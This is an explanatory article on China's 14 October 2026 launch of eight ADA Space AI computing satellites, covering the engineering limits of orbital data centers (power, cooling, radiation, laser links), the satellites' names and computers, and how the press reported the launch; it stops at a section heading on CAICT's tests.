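# China's October 2026 launch of eight AI computing satellites, and the orbital data-center projects around it

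## How a satellite can do AI computing, and what limits it

A computing satellite's main payload is a set of processors that run programs in orbit, including programs its operators send up after launch. Nearly every satellite carries a computer, but usually a modest one that steers the craft and prepares its measurements to send to the ground. A computing satellite carries the kind of chips that run artificial-intelligence models in data centers on Earth. On 14 October 2026, a Chinese commercial rocket put eight computing satellites into orbit for ADA Space, a Chengdu company that plans a network of 2,800. Other companies in China and the United States have proposed their own networks.

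Computing in orbit is difficult because a satellite has to generate all its own electricity, shed its heat without air or water, reach the ground over links that open for minutes at a time, and keep working under constant charged-particle radiation with nobody there to replace a failed board. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists heat, the energy a craft needs in Earth's shadow, signal delay and the limited link to the ground among the constraints that designers can manage but not eliminate.

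### Two reasons to compute in orbit

One reason to compute in orbit is to analyse data on the satellite that collected it, or on a neighbour. A single remote-sensing satellite, the kind that photographs or scans the Earth, produces about 0.1 petabyte (100,000 gigabytes) of data a day, according to an estimate in EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). A low-orbit satellite has four to eight contacts with the ground each day, of five to ten minutes each, according to a satellite executive quoted by 杨 (2025) in *从“天数地算”到“天数天算” 算力新基建启航太空新时代*. Even with eight ten-minute contacts, the link would have to carry about 167 gigabits per second continuously to send all the data down. The leading demonstration of a laser link between low orbit and the ground cited in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*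 (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reached 200 gigabits per second.

In-orbit processing removes most of this traffic. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 did a simple version of this some years ago, using onboard AI to drop cloudy or poor images before transmission (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *AI Infrastructure in Space*, 2026). A more ambitious design would send down only a finding, such as the outline of a flood. The drawback is that nobody can later examine an image the satellite has discarded.

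The other reason is to do computing for people on Earth. An orbital data center would receive questions and files from the ground and send back answers, competing with data centers on the ground. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats this as the hardest case because the data neither start nor end in space, so being in orbit adds no value by itself. The study finds in-orbit processing credible as an early use, along with computing aboard communications networks that already have the lasers, antennas and gateways. *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, likewise argues that the core value of space computing is not in replacing data centers on the ground. A satellite's success at filtering its own images is therefore poor evidence that a fleet of satellites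 could replace a data center on the ground.

### Training, inference and the units of speed

AI computing includes training and inference, which need very different amounts of computing power. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, by running through enormous quantities of text or images. For the largest language models, this takes several months on hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). Inference runs the finished model on a new input. A small model can run on one chip, and Li and colleagues have run a two-billion-parameter model, which takes in both images and text, aboard a satellite not much bigger than a carry-on bag.

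Companies state computing speed in operations per second. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) additions or multiplications a second on floating-point numbers; one POPS is the same count on whole numbers. Neither figure means much without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. INT8 is an eight-bit whole number, which can take 256 evenly spaced values. FP8 and FP16 are floating-point formats of eight and sixteen bits. They use some bits for an exponent, as scientific notation does, so they can represent very small and very large values.

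Operations on fewer bits need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a chip that handles both sizes typically does about twice as many eight-bit operations as sixteen-bit ones. A machine rated at one PFLOPS at FP16 is therefore typically about twice as powerful as one rated at one POPS at INT8. Eight-bit arithmetic suits running a finished model better than training one. A finished model can usually be rounded to eight bits with little loss, but training adds up many tiny corrections that coarse whole numbers would round away. Van Berkel puts a modern rack of AI chips at about 500 PFLOPS, at eight to sixteen bits, for 120 kilowatts of power. At that efficiency, ten kilowatts would support roughly 40 PFLOPS.

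These are nominal speeds, which a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit did useful work on every clock cycle. Sustained speed is what the chip delivers over hours or days. According to van Berkel, the best training runs on the ground achieve 40 to 70 percent of nominal speed. The gap can be far wider in orbit because the satellite may have to switch the computer off.

### Power and the dawn-dusk orbit

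Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. A solar panel that converts 30 percent of it yields 408 watts per square metre, so a 10-kilowatt computer needs about 24.5 square metres of panel. Ten kilowatts would run about 14 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 700 watts each, but leave almost no power for the rest of the satellite. Generating a gigawatt, the scale of the largest data centers on the ground, would take about 2.45 square kilometres of panel.

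Real arrays have to be larger. In Turyshev's base case, a spacecraft that supplies one megawatt to its processors needs 5,640 square metres of new panel, 2.3 times what the simple division gives. The extra area powers pumps, pointing and communications, and makes up for wiring losses, imperfect angles to the Sun and the slow decay of the cells under radiation. At the same ratio, a gigawatt would need more than 5.6 square kilometres.

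Orbit is attractive for computing because solar panels there can work nearly all the time. Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that a panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth. In an ordinary low orbit, however, a satellite spends up to about 35 minutes of each 95-minute lap in Earth's shadow. Batteries must power it during that time, and everything on board cools and then warms again, roughly 25,000 times in five years.

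A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. It runs nearly over the poles, above the line where day meets night, with the Sun always off to one side. To keep this alignment, the plane of the orbit has to turn as Earth travels round the Sun. Earth's radius is about 21 kilometres greater at the equator than at the poles, and the pull of that bulge turns the plane of a tilted orbit. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, calculate the tilt at which the plane turns 0.9856 degrees a day, which keeps it in step with the Sun over the year. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, that tilt is 97.6 degrees to the equator.

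Design studies sometimes overstate how much sunlight this orbit gets. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a concept for a 16-megawatt satellite, assumes continuous sunlight, and Turyshev's table of orbits lists about zero eclipse for a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometres. Cooper and Nikas show that a satellite in such an orbit still passes through Earth's shadow for part of the year. The orbital plane follows the Sun's average position, but the real Sun moves 23.4 degrees north and south with the seasons. Near one solstice it is less than 60 degrees above the orbital plane, and a satellite at 550 kilometres needs 67 degrees to stay out of the shadow. Their formula then gives a little over 20 minutes of darkness per orbit, during which a 10-kilowatt computer that kept running would draw about 3.6 kilowatt-hours from its batteries. Above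 about 1,400 kilometres a well-placed orbit has no eclipses, but the radiation is stronger.

Heavy computing also wears out a satellite's batteries faster. Li and colleagues measured battery discharge on BUPT-1, a small Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications satellite that orbits at about 490 kilometres. In normal operation, its batteries ran down by about 16 percent on a daily average. Several days of continuous computing raised that to about 35 percent, above the design limit of 30 percent. The team estimates that an increase from 25 to 30 percent alone shortens the battery's life by about a quarter.

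### Why cooling is hard in a cold place

Practically all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. On the ground, moving air or water carries that heat away from a server. Space is cold in the sense that almost no radiation arrives from the dark sky, but it contains almost no matter to carry heat away. *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on the physics blog nanoscale views, makes this one of its main objections to data centers in space. The only practical way for a satellite to shed the heat is to radiate it from a surface as infrared.

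The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power of that glow:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. The emissivity ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has a value of 1, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

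A 10-kilowatt computer needs about 12 square metres of flat radiator panel, if the panel is at 300 kelvins (27°C), has an emissivity of 0.9 and has both faces open to space. The fourth power of 300 is 8.1 billion, and multiplying that by σ and by 0.9 gives 413 watts per square metre for each face. The two faces together radiate 827 watts per square metre of panel, and 10,000 watts divided by 827 is about 12. A gigawatt would need about 1.2 square kilometres of panel, half the area of the ideal solar panels that would supply it.

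Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Two-sided panel for 10 kilowatts | Two-sided panel for 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 12.1 m² | 1.21 km² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 6.5 m² | 0.65 km² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 5.2 m² | 0.52 km² |

These areas are too small for a real spacecraft because they leave out the heat the radiator absorbs. Direct sunlight delivers more than three times as much power per square metre as one face of the panel emits at 300 kelvins, so designers turn the panel edge-on to the Sun and give it a reflective coating. The panel also absorbs infrared from Earth and sunlight that Earth reflects. Turyshev calculates that the area must grow by 25 percent if the absorbed heat equals a fifth of what the panel emits, and by 67 percent if it equals two fifths.

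Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, suggests that cooling may be the biggest obstacle the industry has yet to face. Van Berkel finds it plausible that a 100-kilowatt satellite could cool itself passively, without pumps. Much depends on the temperature each assumes. Van Berkel uses 370 kelvins, Elon Musk's figure for the operating temperature of AI chips, and ignores emissivity and absorbed heat. On those assumptions, radiating 40 kilowatts takes 19 square metres of two-sided panel. At 300 kelvins and an emissivity of 0.9, it takes 48 square metres.

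The cooler assumption is more realistic. Turyshev points out that heat loses some degrees at each step as it passes through the chip's package, a cold plate, a fluid loop and the panel itself, so the radiator must run well below the temperature of the chip. A radiator of 48 square metres is still plausible, since SpaceX's current Starlink satellites already unfold about 100 square metres of solar panel, by van Berkel's figures. Cooling therefore seems feasible, but it takes a large radiator and adds mass that a rocket has to lift. Small debris will also puncture a larger radiator more often, so designers have to divide the coolant loops to keep one hole from draining them all.

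Measurements from BUPT-1 show that a small radiator limits how long processors can run at full speed. The satellite carried two AI accelerators that shed heat through a shared aluminium surface with a limit of 30°C. With one accelerator at full load, the surface reached that limit in about nine hours. With both running, it took about forty minutes. The software stopped one task at around fifty minutes, and the satellite cut power to the second accelerator at 110 minutes. In another trial, a model that interprets images and text heated its processor from 45°C to the shutdown threshold of 55°C in 48 seconds, although a single request about a video could need several minutes of processing.

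Li and colleagues addressed this with software that saves the model's partial work and resumes after each shutdown. In orbit, it completed most requests, while the ordinary version completed none. A satellite that small has very little surface for shedding heat, and a larger one with fold-out radiators would run much longer before shutting down. Still, a POPS or PFLOPS figure is of little use for judging any satellite without the number of minutes per orbit that it can sustain that rate.

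### Links to the ground and between satellites

A satellite at 550 kilometres circles the Earth in about 95.5 minutes. *AsterMind V1* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts contact with a ground station at only about 4.5 minutes, even when the satellite passes overhead. Antennas that can work closer to the horizon get more time. The Earth turns about 24 degrees during each orbit, so the next pass is well to the west, and most of the day's fifteen orbits miss the station altogether.

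Short contacts make even routine maintenance slow. BUPT-2, a sister of BUPT-1, has four to six contacts a day, each lasting about ten minutes. At 200 kilobits per second, sending a typical packaged vision program takes 10.7 hours, or about two weeks of contacts. Li and colleagues cut the transmission time by sending only the parts of a program that had changed, which takes seconds for a small revision.

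Users of a public service could not wait for a satellite's next pass overhead. In the system that Guo and colleagues simulate, a user's request goes to a ground gateway, up to whichever communications satellite is in view, across laser links to a satellite with free processors, and back. Laser links carry data on beams of light, and Starlink's satellites already use them to send each other up to 200 gigabits per second. Light covers 550 kilometres in under two milliseconds, so distance alone is a minor problem, but the route keeps changing. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a request can reach ten computing satellites in the time allowed, while a request sent from the same gateway at a different moment can reach only three.

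Clouds also block laser links to the ground. Turyshev assumes a peak rate of 100 gigabits per second, a satellite that has a station in view a fifth of the time, skies that are clear half the time, and a 30 percent loss to overheads. The average rate is then 7 gigabits per second. Four stations in places with independent weather raise it to about 13, and further stations add little. Such a link suits jobs that need much calculation and little data transfer, but not work that constantly reads and writes large files on Earth.

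Training can run for weeks on data sent up in advance. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, calls training and large simulations the strongest near-term use of orbital data centers because they tolerate delay. But chips in training must also exchange results with one another continually. Van Berkel calculates how much data could cross from one half of an 8,000-unit machine to the other. A flat grid of satellites, each with laser links to four neighbours, would have the capacity of about 89 links, and a cube, with six neighbours each, would have that of 400. For a ground data center of the same size, the figure is 4,000 multiplied by the number of links on each rack's switch. Van Berkel concludes that inference in low orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest models there is unlikely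 to be competitive.

The Google team proposes flying the satellites very close together, because a beam spreads less over a short distance and can carry more data. Their example has 81 satellites in a cluster one kilometre in radius, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart, and aims for about 10,000 gigabits per second on each link. So far they have reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a laboratory test. Until such a formation flies, the case for training in orbit rests on calculation, and it is safer to expect satellites to be used for inference.

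### Radiation and the chips

Charged particles harm electronics in two ways. Over years, the accumulated radiation dose degrades a chip until it fails. A single particle can also flip a bit at any moment, which may crash the program or just change a number. Manufacturers make radiation-hardened chips, but van Berkel notes that these are expensive, slower and several generations behind, which rules them out for large-scale AI. Computing at that scale in orbit therefore depends on how well ordinary chips tolerate radiation.

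Google tested its own AI chip, the Trillium TPU, in a proton beam. The team expects a chip behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium to absorb about 150 rads of radiation a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rads. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) cites earlier NASA tests of commercial graphics chips, which found no permanent failures at doses up to 6,000 rads.

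The radiation margin depends heavily on shielding. Turyshev estimates that a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometres, behind only a few millimetres of aluminium, would receive roughly 5,000 rads in five years. At that rate, the memory would reach the dose at which it starts to have problems in about two years. At 1,200 kilometres the five-year dose rises to 12,000 to 20,000 rads, so an operator who moves to a higher orbit to escape the Earth's shadow must add shielding or accept shorter-lived chips.

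Flipped bits matter more to training than to inference. The Google team observed one silent error, a wrong result with no warning, for about every 17 rads of radiation. In orbit, each chip would have about nine such errors a year, or one in roughly three million inferences if it runs one per second. The team considers that probably acceptable. At the same rate, a training job on 10,000 chips would have about ten errors an hour, any of which could affect the model's parameters. The team leaves the effect on training to further study.

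Over several months, BUPT-1's unhardened processors showed no radiation errors, while overheating stopped tasks twice. Li and colleagues conclude that in low orbit, heat and energy limit computing before radiation does. That seems right for small satellites on short missions, but the results are weaker evidence about large fleets, because a handful of devices would produce few errors in that time and silent errors would not appear in a log. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) documents silent errors in a small image-recognition system under a proton beam. The output could be wrong while the program kept running and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal. Running every calculation twice and comparing the answers would expose most such errors but halve the computing speed.

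## The launch of 14 October 2026

ADA Space's eight satellites lifted off at 7:40 pm Beijing time from the Dongfeng commercial space innovation pilot zone at Jiuquan in northwest China. They flew on a Zhuque-2E rocket, serial number Y4, built by the private Chinese company LandSpace. According to Xinhua's *China's Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* (2026), the rocket released ten satellites into their planned orbits. The other two came from Lanta Intelligence, which develops laser links for satellites.

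ADA Space designed its eight satellites for dawn-dusk orbits, and the launch time is consistent with that. Jiuquan uses Beijing time but lies about 20 degrees west of the meridian on which Beijing time is based, so solar time there is about 80 minutes behind the clock. The rocket launched at about 6:20 p.m. solar time, when the Earth's rotation had carried the launch site close to the plane of a dawn-dusk orbit. Xinhua did not report the satellites' altitude.

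ADA Space announced Group 02, the second set of satellites in its Star-Compute programme, at a 2025 conference in Tai'an, taibo.cn reported. In March 2026 the company signed an agreement with a launch provider to put eight computing satellites into orbit that year. On 1 September, 43 days before the launch, it held a send-off ceremony at its satellite base in Taizhou, on China's east coast. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *国星宇航“星算”计划02组首批8颗卫星将于近期择机发射* (2026) that the satellites would launch soon and then form a network with the twelve of Group 01.

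### The eight satellites and their names

ADA Space numbers its satellites in a series called Star Era (星时代), which runs across its programmes. This rocket carried number 39 and numbers 44 to 50. Each satellite also has a name of its own. 温 (2026), in *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用*, listed all eight from the launch site for the newspaper National Business Daily:

| Star Era number | Name | What the name refers to |
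|---|---|---|
| 39 | 东太空 ("East Space") | Unclear |
| 44 | 东方天算 (Dongfang Tiansuan) | A Shanghai company that makes computers for satellites |
| 45 | 琏升国星一号 (Liansheng Guoxing-1) | Probably Liansheng Technology, a listed company, joined with ADA Space's own Chinese name |
| 46 | 名创优品YOYO (Miniso YOYO) | Miniso, a chain of shops selling toys and household goods |
| 47 | 《对话》 ("Dialogue") | Probably the talk show of that name on Chinese state television |
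| 48 | 四川科技 ("Sichuan Science and Technology") | ADA Space's home province |
| 49 | 铂力特 (Bright Laser Technologies) | A maker of metal 3D-printing equipment |
| 50 | 天铁科技-卫星隔振 ("Tiantie Technology – Satellite Vibration Isolation") | A maker of vibration-damping products |

A company named on a satellite may not own it. ADA Space sells naming and branding as a service, builds whole satellites for customers, and develops others jointly with partners. The launch reports do not specify which arrangement applies to each satellite. Miniso is a retailer with no obvious use for a computer in orbit, so its name is most likely advertising. Tiantie and Bright Laser Technologies may have supplied parts, since vibration damping and 3D printing can both be used in building satellites, but this is a guess based on the names.

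The arrangement with Dongfang Tiansuan is the best documented. In a statement the day after the launch, 东方天算 (2026) described Star Era-44, which is named after the company, as the pilot satellite of its planned "Pearl constellation", a network it had announced in September. It also said that six of the eight satellites carried computers it had developed.

A satellite's name can also reflect who developed and funded it. Star Era-15, launched in September 2024, is also called the "Hong Kong Youth" science satellite. ADA Space developed it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the city's innovation and technology agency helped fund it (Qianjiang Evening News, 2024).

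### What "first batch of the second group" means

Before the launch, ADA Space called the satellites the "first batch" of Group 02, and some reports on the night repeated the phrase, which suggests that more Group 02 satellites will follow. 第一财经's *29天两连发！朱雀二号改进型火箭“一箭十星”发射成功* (2026) describes them slightly differently, as the group's first satellites in dawn-dusk orbit, which would allow for later members in other orbits.

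ADA Space's later announcements, however, suggest that it closed Group 02 at eight satellites. On 13 November, five Group 03 satellites came off the production line in Taizhou, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026), and the company planned to link them with the satellites of Groups 01 and 02 already in orbit. In an announcement on 25 November, carried in 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026), it described Group 02 as a constellation of eight satellites. The company did not explain in either announcement what became of a second batch.

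### The other two spacecraft

Lanta's two satellites are Guangchuan-03 and Guangchuan-04 (光传, roughly "light transmission"). They are testing faster laser links with larger apertures, onboard processing, a new solar array, and a unit that combines laser communication with routing. Their two predecessors went up on the first Zhuque-2E in November 2024. Those satellites have since sent data by laser at 400 gigabits per second and tested a flexible solar array that unrolls in orbit, according to *朱雀二号改进型遥四一箭十星，搭载计算星座组网卫星* (宋, 2026).

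Lanta is probably more than an ordinary customer of LandSpace. 李 and 倪 (2026) wrote in *朱雀二号第10次飞行圆满成功 一箭10星再拓星箭协同新实践* that LandSpace is building up its satellite networking abilities "through" Lanta. This wording implies a business tie, but they do not say what kind.

A third company reported satellites on the flight. Yusuan Xinghe (宇算星河), based in Guangzhou, plans a network of 24 computing satellites called the Pazhou constellation. Its first two left Jiuquan at 7:40 that evening on an improved Zhuque-2, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *探索“天数天算”，琶洲太空智算星组两颗算力卫星成功发射* (2026). A promotional article, 中金在线's *宇算星河打破“天上拍照、地面计算”范式！打造原生天基大模型在轨闭环，构筑太空AI星际之门* (2026), gives the same time. However, ADA Space's eight satellites and Lanta's two already account for all ten spacecraft listed as aboard.

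Yusuan Xinghe's satellites are probably two of ADA Space's eight. Yusuan Xinghe describes them as computing satellites that will run AI models and exchange data by laser, which fits the eight much better than it fits Lanta's communications tests. Haizhu, the Guangzhou district that backs the project, planned to rely on a leading industry company to deploy the first satellites. ADA Space, which builds computing satellites for others, would fit that role. Dongfang Tiansuan's claim to Star Era-44 also shows that two companies can count the same spacecraft in different networks.

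There is no direct confirmation that the Pazhou pair were among the eight satellites. None of the eight names refers to Yusuan Xinghe or Pazhou, and the Southern Metropolis Daily article does not mention ADA Space. Neither account of the pair gives Star Era numbers, so it is unclear which two they would be. It is also unclear whether Yusuan Xinghe bought the satellites or only the right to use them.

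China's computing satellites are easy to overcount because companies' announcements overlap. The announcements by ADA Space, Yusuan Xinghe and Dongfang Tiansuan add up to eleven satellites from this launch, but the rocket almost certainly carried only eight.

### The rocket and the shared launch

The Zhuque-2E has two stages and burns liquid methane with liquid oxygen. LandSpace develops the engines in Huzhou and assembles the rocket in Jiaxing, both in Zhejiang province. The same engines power the larger, reusable Zhuque-3. In Xinhua's *Chinese Zhuque-2E rocket transports 10 satellites into space* (2026), LandSpace says that sharing parts lowers its costs and lets it test improvements on both models.

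The rocket can lift six tons to low Earth orbit, or four tons to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 kilometres, according to Yicai Global's *China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space* (2026). The plane of a sun-synchronous orbit, such as a dawn-dusk orbit, keeps a nearly constant angle to the Sun. Part of the difference in capacity comes from the Earth's rotation. The ground at Jiuquan's latitude moves east at about 350 metres per second, which gives a rocket heading east a head start. Sun-synchronous orbits are near-polar, so a rocket bound for one flies roughly north or south and doesn't benefit from that speed. At 500 kilometres or above, the ten satellites could have averaged at most 400 kilograms each, including their share of the frame that held them.

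The satellites sharing the rocket differed in weight and shape, so LandSpace mounted satellites on the faces of a square column inside the nose cone, which is 4.2 metres across. The column can also carry large flat satellites in a stack. Engineers had to choose a release order that would keep the satellites from hitting one another. The second stage can restart its engine several times and throttle down to half its thrust, which reduces the strain on the satellites during the climb.

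Ma Haijing, LandSpace's head of marketing, told Yicai (第一财经) that customers who share a launch don't have to wait until they can fill a rocket themselves, and that using all of the rocket's space and lifting capacity helps lower each customer's costs. Ma gave no price, so the size of the saving is unknown. Customers on a shared flight depend on one another's schedules and usually have to accept similar orbits. If the rocket fails, they all lose their satellites. ADA Space lost two experimental satellites to a rocket failure in January 2026.

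The previous Zhuque-2E had flown 29 days earlier, on 15 September, with ten satellites for an internet network. Xinhua called that flight the first large-scale deployment of internet satellites by a private Chinese rocket. The September rocket had the serial number Y7, so LandSpace does not fly its rockets in numerical order. Ma attributed the short gap to preparing several missions in parallel, continuous production and standard launch procedures. The October flight was only the tenth of the Zhuque-2 series, which first flew in December 2022, so one 29-day gap is weak evidence that LandSpace can keep up a pace of about twelve Zhuque-2E launches a year.

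### How the press reported the launch

Chinese state media presented the launch as progress towards a national computing network in space. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026) was the first detailed English account, published in the state-run Global Times 35 minutes after liftoff. Deng called the launch "another step forward" for the 2,800-satellite plan and devoted most of the article to the planned experiments, especially training AI models in orbit. Xinhua's shorter English report two hours later covered the same plan and experiments. Both reports took their technical details from ADA Space.

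Much of the Chinese coverage also came from the companies. 温 and 东方天算 used almost the same sentence to announce the launch, and 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026) attributes its list of satellites and their equipment to ADA Space. These reports therefore don't independently confirm each other. "Complete success" on launch night meant that the rocket had reached orbit and released its satellites, since their computers and cooling systems had not yet been tested in orbit.

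Regional reports emphasized different parts of the launch. 李 and 倪, writing for a Zhejiang news site, highlighted the rocket's local factories. Southern Metropolis Daily, in Guangzhou, covered only the two Pazhou satellites and presented them as a milestone for Haizhu's space-computing industry.

Yicai Global was more restrained than the Global Times, describing the eight as "compute test satellites" sent up to verify technology for a future network. This was a fairer description of what had reached orbit that night. RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, ran a one-paragraph item, *China impulsa su ambiciosa red espacial de IA con 8 nuevos satélites* (2026). It repeated ADA Space's plans without assessing them, but included a post from the launch-tracking account CNSpaceflight that put liftoff at 11:40 UTC, the same time given in the Chinese reports.

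## What the eight satellites carry and what they did in orbit

The eight satellites carry high-performance computers, laser terminals for sending data to one another and to the ground, and low-light cameras, according to the company information that 凤凰网科技 published on launch night. ADA Space did not list each satellite's equipment separately. The company also planned to test very large fold-out radiators and a liquid cooling loop for about 10 kilowatts of heat. The list of planned tests in 东方财富网's *朱雀二号一箭十星！国星宇航“星算”计划8颗卫星成功入轨* (2026) also includes training a foundation model in orbit. Foundation models are large AI models, like those behind chatbots, that developers adapt to many tasks.

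On 25 November, six weeks after the launch, ADA Space announced the first results for the computers, the cooling and the training. The results and a statement from one of its suppliers show that the eight satellites differ from one another.

### Six small computers and one large one

Each of the six Dongfang Tiansuan computers has a peak speed of about 2 PFLOPS and 16 terabytes of storage, according to the company. The company designed them to run trained models, with built-in monitoring and fault recovery. It did not give the numerical precision for the 2 PFLOPS figure. If it is FP8, each computer is about as fast as a single Nvidia H100 chip.

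Sixteen terabytes is ample for AI models, since a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter. But a remote-sensing satellite that produced 0.1 petabyte of images a day, the estimate quoted earlier, would fill it in less than four hours.

Another satellite, which ADA Space calls Libra 32P (天秤座32P), has a nominal speed of 32 PFLOPS at FP8, sixteen times that of a Dongfang Tiansuan computer. Dongfang Tiansuan mentions no computer that powerful, so the Libra's probably came from ADA Space or another supplier. Nobody has described the computer on the one remaining satellite.

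Libra seems to be a type of satellite, since ADA Space unveiled an earlier model called Libra 10 in October 2025, at the conference where it announced Group 02. Taibo Network's *The "Libra 10" satellite made its debut* (2025) gives its speed as more than 10 POPS, so the number in each name appears to be the nominal speed in POPS. None of the eight satellites has Libra in its public name, and ADA Space has not said which of them is the 32P.

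The reports differ on how many of the eight are Libras. *Proyecto chino "Cómputo Estelar" completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (Deng and Li, 2026) describes one satellite called Libra. *总算力规模达近50POPS！ 全球在轨最大算力星座在中国* (东方财富网, 2026) uses a phrase that could mean one Libra satellite or several, because Chinese nouns have no plural ending. The slower satellites may therefore also be Libras, but they cannot have the same 32 PFLOPS computer, because two of those would exceed the roughly 50 POPS that ADA Space gives for all its Star-Compute satellites together. That total is also too small to include a Libra 10, so the model unveiled with the group seems not to have flown in it.

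### The undisclosed chips

Neither ADA Space nor Dongfang Tiansuan has named the chips in its computers. By contrast, the developers of a Three-Body Computing Constellation satellite launched in July 2026 said the Chinese company MetaX made its graphics processors, according to Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026).

The choice of chip matters because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a network of 2,800 satellites would need a steady supply. Dongfang Tiansuan plans to test Chinese-made and optical processors on later satellites. It is unclear from its statement whether the six computers now in orbit already use Chinese chips.

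The Libra's rating is plausible for existing hardware. Nvidia gives the same figure, 32 PFLOPS at FP8, for its DGX H100, a ground server that holds eight H100 chips and draws up to about 10 kilowatts. The matching figures do not show which chips the Libra uses, since a set of Chinese processors could also reach 32 PFLOPS.

Nvidia's nominal figure of 32 PFLOPS applies only when the chips can skip half of the multiplications because those parameters are zero. Ordinary training cannot use this shortcut, so it runs at 16 PFLOPS at most. ADA Space has not said whether its own figure relies on a similar shortcut.

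### The cooling loop and the radiators

Probably only the Libra carries the 10-kilowatt cooling system. A 32-PFLOPS computer as efficient as van Berkel's modern rack would draw about 7.7 kilowatts, and a 2-PFLOPS computer would draw about half a kilowatt. A satellite can shed half a kilowatt of heat through a much simpler radiator.

In a loop of this kind, a pump pushes liquid through channels in metal plates pressed against the chips. The liquid warms up, flows through pipes into the radiator wings, transfers its heat to the panels and returns to the pump. Solid metal would conduct the heat too slowly over several metres. To carry 10 kilowatts, the pump would have to move about a quarter of a litre a second if the coolant held as much heat as water and warmed by 10 degrees at the chips.

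The radiators have to fold because a 10-kilowatt computer needs at least 12 square metres of panel at room temperature, and the Libra shared a nose cone 4.2 metres across with nine other spacecraft. Folding adds risk because the coolant has to cross the hinge without leaking, and nobody can replace a worn pump in orbit. ADA Space calls the radiators "ultra-large" but has not published their area, coolant or operating temperature.

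The company has also published nothing about the Libra's solar panels or batteries, which matter as much as the radiators. A 10-kilowatt cooling system is of little use on a satellite that can supply only 5 kilowatts of power.

### Laser links and cameras

Some of the laser terminals link satellites to each other, and others link them to the ground. ADA Space has not given a data rate for either kind. It told Deng beforehand that the satellites would test an interconnected laser network, which could let several spacecraft share a computing job.

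ADA Space also plans to connect the new satellites with the twelve in Group 01, which is likely to be harder than connecting satellites within Group 02. Satellites that follow one another around the same orbit stay at nearly constant distances, so their laser terminals need little tracking. Groups launched separately usually orbit in different planes, where their satellites may pass each other at several kilometres a second. The terminals then have to re-establish the link on a later pass.

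The low-light cameras suit a dawn-dusk orbit because the ground below is dim most of the time. Such cameras can also photograph city lights and ships at night. ADA Space has not published the cameras' resolution or said which satellites carry them.

A computing satellite with a camera can analyse its own images, but China's planners also want computing satellites to analyse images from other satellites. Xie Lina, a deputy director at CAICT, the state institute that tested the satellites, told Deng and Li that imaging satellites could send their pictures to computing satellites by laser. Xie said this could cut the time needed for a disaster warning from several hours to seconds. That reduction would depend more on the laser links than on the speed of the computers.

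### How the programme reaches 50 POPS

ADA Space put Star-Compute's total at about 50 POPS in its announcement of 25 November, and at "nearly 50" in the press release the next day. It gave no breakdown, but the figures for the separate computers add up to almost exactly 50 POPS. The figure for Group 01 comes from Xinhua's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025).

| Part of the programme | Nominal speed | Precision |
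|---|---|---|
| Libra 32P | 32 PFLOPS | FP8 |
| Six Dongfang Tiansuan computers | about 12 PFLOPS | Not stated |
| Group 01 (twelve satellites) | 5 POPS | Whole numbers, size not stated |
| Sum | about 49 | Mixed |

If this reconstruction is right, the eighth satellite of Group 02 adds 1 POPS at most. The sum also mixes floating-point and whole-number operations, which ADA Space reports under a single unit. If Dongfang Tiansuan's 2 PFLOPS were an FP16 figure, its six computers would perform about twice as many operations at eight bits, bringing the total to roughly 61. The match with 50 suggests either that the computers' figures are for FP8 or that ADA Space added the different kinds of figures without converting them.

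The company calls Star-Compute the largest computing constellation in orbit, but a single satellite, the Libra, provides nearly two thirds of its computing speed. Without the Libra, the total would fall to about 17 POPS. The total also includes satellites that Zhejiang Lab counts in its own network. In van Berkel's comparison, 50 PFLOPS is about a tenth of the computing speed of one rack on the ground.

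The six Dongfang Tiansuan computers have a total of 96 terabytes of storage, more than three times the 30 terabytes on Group 01's twelve satellites.

### What CAICT tested

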